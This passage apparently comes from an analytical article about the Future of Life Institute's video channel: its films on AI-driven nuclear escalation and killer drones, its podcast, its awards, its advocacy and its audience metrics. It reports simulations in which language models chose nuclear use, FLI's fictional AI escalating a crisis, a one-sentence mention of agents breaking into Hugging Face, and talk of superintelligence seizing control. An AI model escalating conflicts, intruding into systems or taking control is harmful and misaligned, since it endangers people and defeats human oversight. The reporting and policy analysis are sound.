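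This is why approval by a human may achieve little. In the story, the machines' first moves are too minor to need approval. By the time people have to decide something serious, machines have supplied both the alarming facts and the options. There are precedents in conventional war, such as in 2003, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down several friendly aircraft even though they had human operators. When TIME asked Tegmark whether military guardrails could solve the problem, he replied that "nominal human involvement" does not guarantee meaningful control, and that guardrails would not fix cyber vulnerabilities either.

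Chaudhry and Klein wanted the United States to ban or severely restrict AI in the most dangerous military decisions, and to require meaningful human control at every step instead of only at the end. They wanted the same requirement written into law for conventional weapons. They also asked for tougher procurement tests, more research, American leadership on international standards, better hotlines and a promise never to strike first. The hotlines may be the most useful, because they would help in a crisis whether or not AI had caused it.

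### Would leaders ever hand over the decision?

*Artificial Escalation* has had much less independent discussion than *Slaughterbots*. The *Bulletin* article was FLI's own, and the TIME piece was an email interview with Tegmark. FLI announced the film in its newsletter *Hollywood Talks AI*, which then had about 29,000 subscribers. FLI publicised a view count for *Slaughterbots* but doesn't list one on its page for *Artificial Escalation*. The best objections come from people writing about nuclear AI in general.

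*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, responds to a King's College London study in which language models chose to use nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. It mentions FLI only as a funder of research in the field. The commentary argues that such studies assume a leader who would let a machine decide or would follow its advice blindly. It says elected politicians trust their own judgment too much for that, and autocrats even more so. It also argues that armies have little need for AI in nuclear decisions. AI helps them find and hit thousands of moving targets, as in the 2026 war with Iran, but most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance. The commentary cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

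This is a good argument against the idea that an AI will soon have launch authority. But in FLI's story nobody gives it that authority. The people who defer to TLDR are mostly officers, and the president acts on a situation that machines have already made worse. The AI also enters through conventional command, where armies are adopting AI fastest, and spreads because the conventional and nuclear networks are connected. A few strategists see a reason to automate more. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective, and a threat to retaliate is easier to believe if killing the leader would not prevent it.

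The AI Frontiers commentator concedes much of the rest. He thinks AI is already making war more likely through arms racing, miscalculation and faster weapons. Leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and respond, and he warns that manoeuvring hypersonic missiles could cut this to less than ten. He disagrees with FLI mainly about priorities. He would restrict those missiles first, and regards promises to keep AI away from the launch button as mostly symbolic.

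In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay expects AI to matter mainly by changing how people think about escalation. He gave language models military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, then ran hundreds of simulated crises, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. The side that used nuclear weapons first usually did so when it was about to lose the conventional war, well before the state itself was in danger. The strikes were often limited, and most wars ended in stalemate or bargaining rather than the all-out exchange in FLI's film.

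Keay found the same pattern in exercises with human players, but this is weaker support than it seems, because the models had learned from the writings of strategists like these players. His simulations also concern deliberate choices, while the war in FLI's film results from accidents. The simulations could do harm if a leader concluded from them that a nuclear war would stay limited. Still, Keay wants to use AI for study in peacetime, when people have time to check the results, and FLI could accept that while still wanting AI kept out of a live crisis.

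### What governments have promised

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was China's first such agreement with the United States, and Scharre and Depp call it a valuable first step. But it would not have prevented the war in FLI's story, in which people make the decision to launch. In May 2026, the Trump administration went further and promised to keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions, which should cover at least some of the advice he receives. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists similar commitments from Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but notes that there are no agreed definitions. Russia objects to the phrase "meaningful human control", which is central to FLI's proposals, because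 international law does not define it.

The Federation of American Scientists reached a similar conclusion in 2025. The 30 people at its workshop knew of no American guidance or measures for judging whether a new use of AI in NC3 was safe. Its 2026 meeting, with more than 60 people, recommended clear limits on AI in nuclear decisions and safeguards to stop tools built for maintenance or logistics from drifting into more dangerous roles. FLI funded both reports and helped to convene both meetings. Aguirre wrote a background paper for the first, parts of which repeat FLI's 2023 recommendations almost word for word. The reports are therefore not independent support for FLI, though the second is more balanced than the film, since participants in the 2026 meeting did not agree on whether AI would make nuclear weapons safer or more dangerous overall.

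Donald Trump and Xi have since gone a little further. In September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. That would address the failed calls in FLI's story. They met again in Shenzhen in November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the account of the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said at one point that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and at another that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. If it covers only major actions, an AI could still raise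 alert levels and ready missile defences by itself, which is how the spiral in FLI's story begins.

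## What does the channel publish now, and who watches it?

The channel became famous for fiction, but FLI now publishes mostly interviews and talks there. These make up most of the ten videos from May 2026 listed on Social Discovery's *Future of Life Institute*, a page of channel statistics. The average video over the previous year was an hour long.

### The podcast

FLI has run a podcast since 2015. By mid-2026, Play Podcasts listed 269 episodes of the *Future of Life Institute Podcast*, or about 310 hours. Ariel Conn, who handled FLI's communications, hosted most of the early ones. The busiest year was 2019, with 55 episodes, probably because Conn also made a series of interviews about climate change that autumn.

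Lucas Perry's episodes were longer and more technical. He ran the AI Alignment Podcast, a series about how to make AI systems do what people want. In March 2020 he interviewed Paul Scharre, who had ridiculed *Slaughterbots* a little over two years earlier. In the Future of Life Institute's transcript, *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), Perry began by asking listeners to keep in mind how countries will deal with subtler problems later if they can't agree that AI should not decide to kill.

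Scharre told listeners to picture the Terminator "and then just throw that away". He preferred to compare autonomous weapons to cars, which gain a little more autonomy with each model. Some governments, he said, argue that the laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians, so a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers would be welcome. Their opponents point to landmines. Armies could lawfully use mines if they marked and recorded the minefields, but many scattered them from the air, and campaigners concluded that only a ban would work. Scharre called the same reasoning about autonomous weapons "pretty reasonable and defensible". He also worried that these weapons would remove one of the last checks on a dictator, since soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on their own people. FLI gave Scharre, its best-known critic, more than an hour, and he made a better case for a ban than his attack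 on the film would suggest.

The current host, Gus Docker, covers more topics in each episode than Perry did. The Future of Life Institute (2026) show notes for his April conversation with the forecaster Peter Wildeford include chapters on whether AI is a bubble, robots and jobs, the security implications of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, and how to forecast. In their interview, Perry and Scharre discussed weapons for more than an hour before turning to the long-term risks of AI.

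The channel's range had widened further by autumn 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Visualizing Moloch* page lists two episodes about other people's short films, one on the AI race and one on "AI-powered social erasure", and a conversation with Sherry Turkle, who studies people's attachments to machines. In November the channel published two episodes on swarms of AI agents, one of them about the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The institute released *Give AI Rights, Lose Control Forever*, with Anthony Aguirre, on 2 December.

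Three of the eight guests on those autumn lists are founders of FLI: Aguirre, Max Tegmark and Meia Chita-Tegmark. They know the subject, but they are less likely than someone like Scharre to challenge FLI's views.

### Films about disasters that didn't happen

FLI publishes films about the winners of its Future of Life Award. It has given the award every year since 2017 to people who, in its view, helped to preserve humanity's future and got little credit for it.

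The first winner was Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine near Cuba in October 1962. American ships were dropping small charges to force it to the surface, and the captain, who had lost contact with Moscow, wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. Arkhipov refused to agree. He had died in 1998, so his family accepted the award. Stanislav Petrov, the officer who disbelieved a false missile alarm in 1983, won in 2018, a year after his death.

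Later awards went mostly to people who had changed policy or led large campaigns. The biologist Matthew Meselson won for helping persuade the Nixon administration to give up biological weapons, a decision Stuart Russell cites as a precedent for banning autonomous weapons. FLI has also honoured people who helped eradicate smallpox or protect the ozone layer.

Of these films, "How two films saved the world from nuclear war" reveals the most about the channel itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Our content* page dates it to 13 November 2023. It is about *WarGames* and *The Day After*, both from 1983, whose makers won that year's award. Ronald Reagan watched both. After *WarGames* he asked his top general whether someone could really break into military computers, and a directive on computer security followed. FLI was in effect giving a prize for what it had tried to do with *Slaughterbots*.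 The title overstates the films' effect, though, since Reagan had plenty of other reasons to fear nuclear war and to negotiate.

The award winners set different kinds of example. Arkhipov and Petrov each said no at the right moment, and most people would conclude that the world was lucky. That supports keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons, as *Artificial Escalation* argues, but it gives little basis for a plan. The ozone treaty is closer to what FLI wants for AI, because governments agreed to phase out a profitable product, though it helped that chemical companies could sell substitutes.

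The 2024 award differs from the others because nobody knows yet whether the disaster its winners worried about has been averted. It went to James Moor, Steve Omohundro and Batya Friedman for early work on the ethics and safety of computing, according to the Future of Life Institute's annual report.

### From a pause to jobs and the family

In its explainers, FLI also proposes an alternative to autonomous AI systems that replace people. It calls this alternative tool AI, meaning systems that assist people and stay under their control. The channel had a different message in September 2023, when it published "The AI Pause. What's Next?" and "Regulate AI Now", six months after FLI's open letter asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems.

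The titles then changed as follows.

| Date | Video | What it asks viewers to support |
|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2024 | "Why we should build Tool AI, not AGI" | Useful AI under human control, without building AGI |
| 6 March 2025 | "We Can't Stop AI – Here's What To Do Instead" | Closing the route to AGI and superintelligence |
| 9 October 2025 | "7 Laws To Stop AI From Killing Us All" | Legislation |
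| May 2026 | Videos on jobs, chatbots and the family, and democracy | AI tools instead of AI replacements |

The first is a talk that Tegmark gave at a technology conference, which the Future of Life Institute posted just before Christmas. The March 2025 video promotes an essay by Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human*. He defines dangerous AI as a system that combines high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and argues that a system with only one or two of these can be fairly safe. To keep companies from combining all three, he wants governments to track and cap the computing power that goes into a model, make developers liable for harm, and set safety rules that tighten as systems become more dangerous. These demands are much more specific than a pause and have no end date.

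The Future of Life Institute's *7 Laws To Stop AI From Killing Us All* (2025) came out on the same day as a video called "ChatGPT in a robot does exactly what experts warned". Seven months later, the threats in the titles were closer to everyday life: "Why the job market is collapsing", "Why AI Chatbots Are a Rival to the Family" and "How AI could end democracy forever". The demand had hardly changed since 2024. Aguirre's podcast episode that month was called "Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements". The institute's chapter list for it runs from attention and attachment to guardrails, verification and international cooperation.

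Politics probably explains much of the change. In March 2026 FLI announced a "Pro-Human" declaration with conservative, progressive and civil society groups. FLI's *Communications* page also describes a national advertising campaign, an assembly of more than 650 leaders and advocates in Washington, and a partnership with Florida's governor on harm from AI companions. People who disagree on most other issues can agree that a chatbot shouldn't come between parents and children. The episode on the family, with Michael Toscano, has chapters on companion design and the Catholic response to AI, according to FLI. Vitalik Buterin, FLI's biggest donor, has complained about roughly this move from existential risk to cultural and political advocacy.

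In spring 2026 the channel also disputed an attractive argument for building superintelligence, that it might cure cancer. Sam Harris had raised this possibility at Asilomar in 2017. In a March 2026 podcast episode, FLI's Emilia Javorsky, a physician and scientist, argued that intelligence is not the main obstacle, because biology is complicated, the data are often poor, and the incentives in medicine are bad. Within two weeks, the channel published two videos on why AI can't easily cure cancer.

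Javorsky's argument is in slight tension with the rest of the channel. If superintelligence could take control from humanity, it seems odd that it would struggle to cure cancer. Both could be true, because clinical trials take years however clever the researcher is, while a takeover might not involve a similar wait. But a machine that much more capable than people might also find ways to get better data, which would reduce the obstacles she describes.

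### "Doomers" and donors

Critics of the channel's message tend to call it alarmist, and some are suspicious of its funders. According to Summify's *Future of Life Institute*, an automated summary of podcast mentions, the hosts of the *All-In Podcast*, a show by technology investors, have described FLI as a group of doomers who think AI will become sentient and replace people. According to the summary, they have also mentioned that FLI is funded by billionaires from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with each dollar.

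The part about sentience is wrong. Russell has said for years that a machine can be dangerous without being self-aware, and Aguirre's essay is about autonomy and power. The charge of alarmism is fairer. FLI says on its communications page that it follows evidence-based methods of risk communication and tries to emphasise the positive steps people can take. "7 Laws To Stop AI From Killing Us All" offers some in its first half, but "How AI could end democracy forever" offers none, and "Why the job market is collapsing" treats a collapse as a fact. The podcast is more measured. Wildeford's episode, released three weeks before the video about jobs, covered both what AI might do to unemployment and how slowly companies adopt new technology.

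EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* entry records $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy, the best-known funder in effective altruism, which is much less than Buterin's gift. FLI says that Buterin gave his money unconditionally, that part of it serves as an endowment, and that this helps guarantee its independence. It also points to more than 1,500 donations of various sizes.

Buterin's complaints are good evidence that FLI doesn't have to listen to its donors, since he dislikes where the organisation has gone and evidently cannot stop it. The drawback is that an organisation that can live off one old gift also doesn't have to persuade new donors that its videos work.

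### Paying other people to make videos

The worry that funders shape a message applies more to the people FLI pays. FLI's Digital Media Accelerator supports creators who explain AI developments to their own audiences, and in 2024 FLI gave $150,000 to Tarbell, an organisation that funds journalists to report on harm from AI.

FLI also runs contests. An early one offered up to $100,000 for plausible and hopeful visions of a future with strong AI. In 2024, FLI ran Superintelligence Imagined, a contest for work that would explain the risks of superintelligence to the general public. It received more than 180 entries, including games, graphic novels and short stories, and awarded $70,000 to six winners. Suzy Shepherd won the $20,000 grand prize for *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film about the writers of a television series who have to work out how a superintelligent villain would behave. This is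 a clever way to make the argument, because when the writers suggest easy ways for the humans to win, a colleague can explain why they would fail.

The next contest was narrower, offering more than $100,000 for digital media that engaged with the ideas in Aguirre's essay, spread them to more people and motivated action. It was closer to advertising, because entrants were competing to publicise one FLI leader's proposals, whereas Shepherd had written an original story about a general subject.

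### How many people watch

The Future of Life Institute had 99,100 YouTube subscribers in June 2026. The latest total for views is from September 2025, when Michaël Trazzi, who also makes videos about AI safety, put it at about 17 million for the whole channel. The channel had grown a good deal since the end of 2017, when *Slaughterbots* alone had 2 million views, but the growth was uneven. The three most popular videos, on slaughterbots and nuclear war, accounted for about 12 million views. Trazzi counted roughly 1 million for the podcast playlist, which is only a few thousand per episode if the playlist includes most of the episodes.

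These numbers also mean that most of the 75 million or more views FLI now claims for the two *Slaughterbots* films must have come from outside the channel.

The newsletter is a better guide to growth in recent years, though some of its readers may never watch a video. It had about 29,000 subscribers when *Artificial Escalation* came out in 2023, more than 40,000 in spring 2025 and more than 70,000 by December 2026.

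The viewers are much harder to identify. On its *Future of Life Institute Podcast* page, Castfox estimates that each new episode gets between 4,500 and 23,000 listeners within a month, and that Sweden, India and New Zealand each account for 22% of the audience. These estimates seem unreliable because the range is so wide and the shares are identical for three such different countries.

### What is a minute of watching worth?

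Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, tried to compare AI safety channels in the way that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, compares health charities. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

**views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment**

They divide the result by the cost of the videos, after subtracting advertising and sponsorship income. The cost includes the makers' time at a market salary. Where a creator sent no data, they assume people watch 33% of a video.

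The last three factors are the quality weights. For audience, a person picked at random from the whole world scores 1, and an audience of only the American president might score a billion. Fidelity measures how well a video gets an important message across, compared with an average minute by Robert Miles, a well-known explainer of AI safety. A video scores 0.5 if someone would swap two minutes of it for one of his. Alignment runs from –1 to 1 and depends on whether the evaluator agrees with the message.

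Abramovitch and Chen found that good channels produce about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. A Super Bowl advertisement would produce about 24, even with a threefold bonus for its mostly American audience and without counting production costs.

A reader estimated, without applying the weights, that *Writing Doom* got about 228 viewer-minutes per dollar. The film had 507,000 views, and if the average viewer watched a third of its 27 minutes, the total is about 4.56 million viewer-minutes. The reader divided that by the $20,000 prize.

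This is a good result, but the prize may be a poor measure of the film's cost. Trazzi thought Shepherd had spent less than $20,000, perhaps less than $10,000, not counting her time. FLI's cost was higher than the single prize, because it could not know in advance which entry would succeed. *Writing Doom* earned about 65 minutes per dollar of the full $70,000 in prizes, not counting any audience the other winners found.

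FLI's own figure is much less reliable. Using the same data, Michael Dickens, another commenter, calculated 35 views per dollar for what the spreadsheet called the FLI podcast, among the best results on his list. But Abramovitch had divided the whole channel's views by a cost of $500,000, which Trazzi took to be a guess at five years of podcasting. Counting only the podcast's million views would lower the figure to 2. If the estimate was meant to cover the whole channel, $500,000 looks far too low, since FLI spent four times as much on education and outreach in 2024 alone. Abramovitch conceded that the numbers had a wide margin of error and that he had perhaps relied on estimates most for FLI, which had not replied to him.

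FLI's audience weight is also a problem. Trazzi's comments indicate that FLI got a 6, the same as other technical podcasts, but most of its views came from films about killer drones, which probably drew a much more general audience.

All three weights are also subjective. Trazzi complained most about an estimate of his TikTok viewing time that was, by his count, about ten times too low, but he also disputed his scores. Abramovitch and Chen had given his YouTube channel an overall quality of 0.2, while he thought it deserved 2.7. A difference that large can reverse a ranking. Miles got a 12 for his audience partly because Abramovitch had asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers and all of them mentioned Miles. Abramovitch had met most of these people at gatherings in San Francisco, and he accepted that this introduced a bias. His general reply was that people should copy the spreadsheet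 and put in their own weights. That is reasonable for a donor who knows what she wants, but the method cannot settle an argument between two people with different tastes.

Others doubted that minutes were the right thing to count. Dickens argued that the hundredth minute someone watches matters far less than the first, so the method favours long videos. Abramovitch thought later minutes were worth only slightly less, and asked when anybody had last acted on a video of under a minute. Another commenter compared counting viewer-minutes to counting the bed nets a charity hands out instead of the people who avoid malaria.

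In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), Trazzi proposed measuring a video's impact by multiplying its views by the share that lead to action. His best example comes from Siliconversations, a small channel that FLI has helped to fund. In May 2025 it published a video that did little except urge viewers to email their representatives about AI. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. A polished film that a much larger channel made with the same campaign group had about 18 times as many views, but Trazzi believed it led to far fewer emails. He admitted that his measure would undervalue a video that starts somebody on a career change years later.

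Abramovitch agreed that he really wanted spending to lead to action, and defended watch time as an imperfect proxy for engagement. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that informs the public about these dangers, replied that his organisation surveys people about AI risk after they see an article or video. On average, 22% changed their minds and kept their new view. These surveys cannot show whether anyone will act, but they measure persuasion, and FLI could survey viewers of its own films for much less than the cost of making a film.
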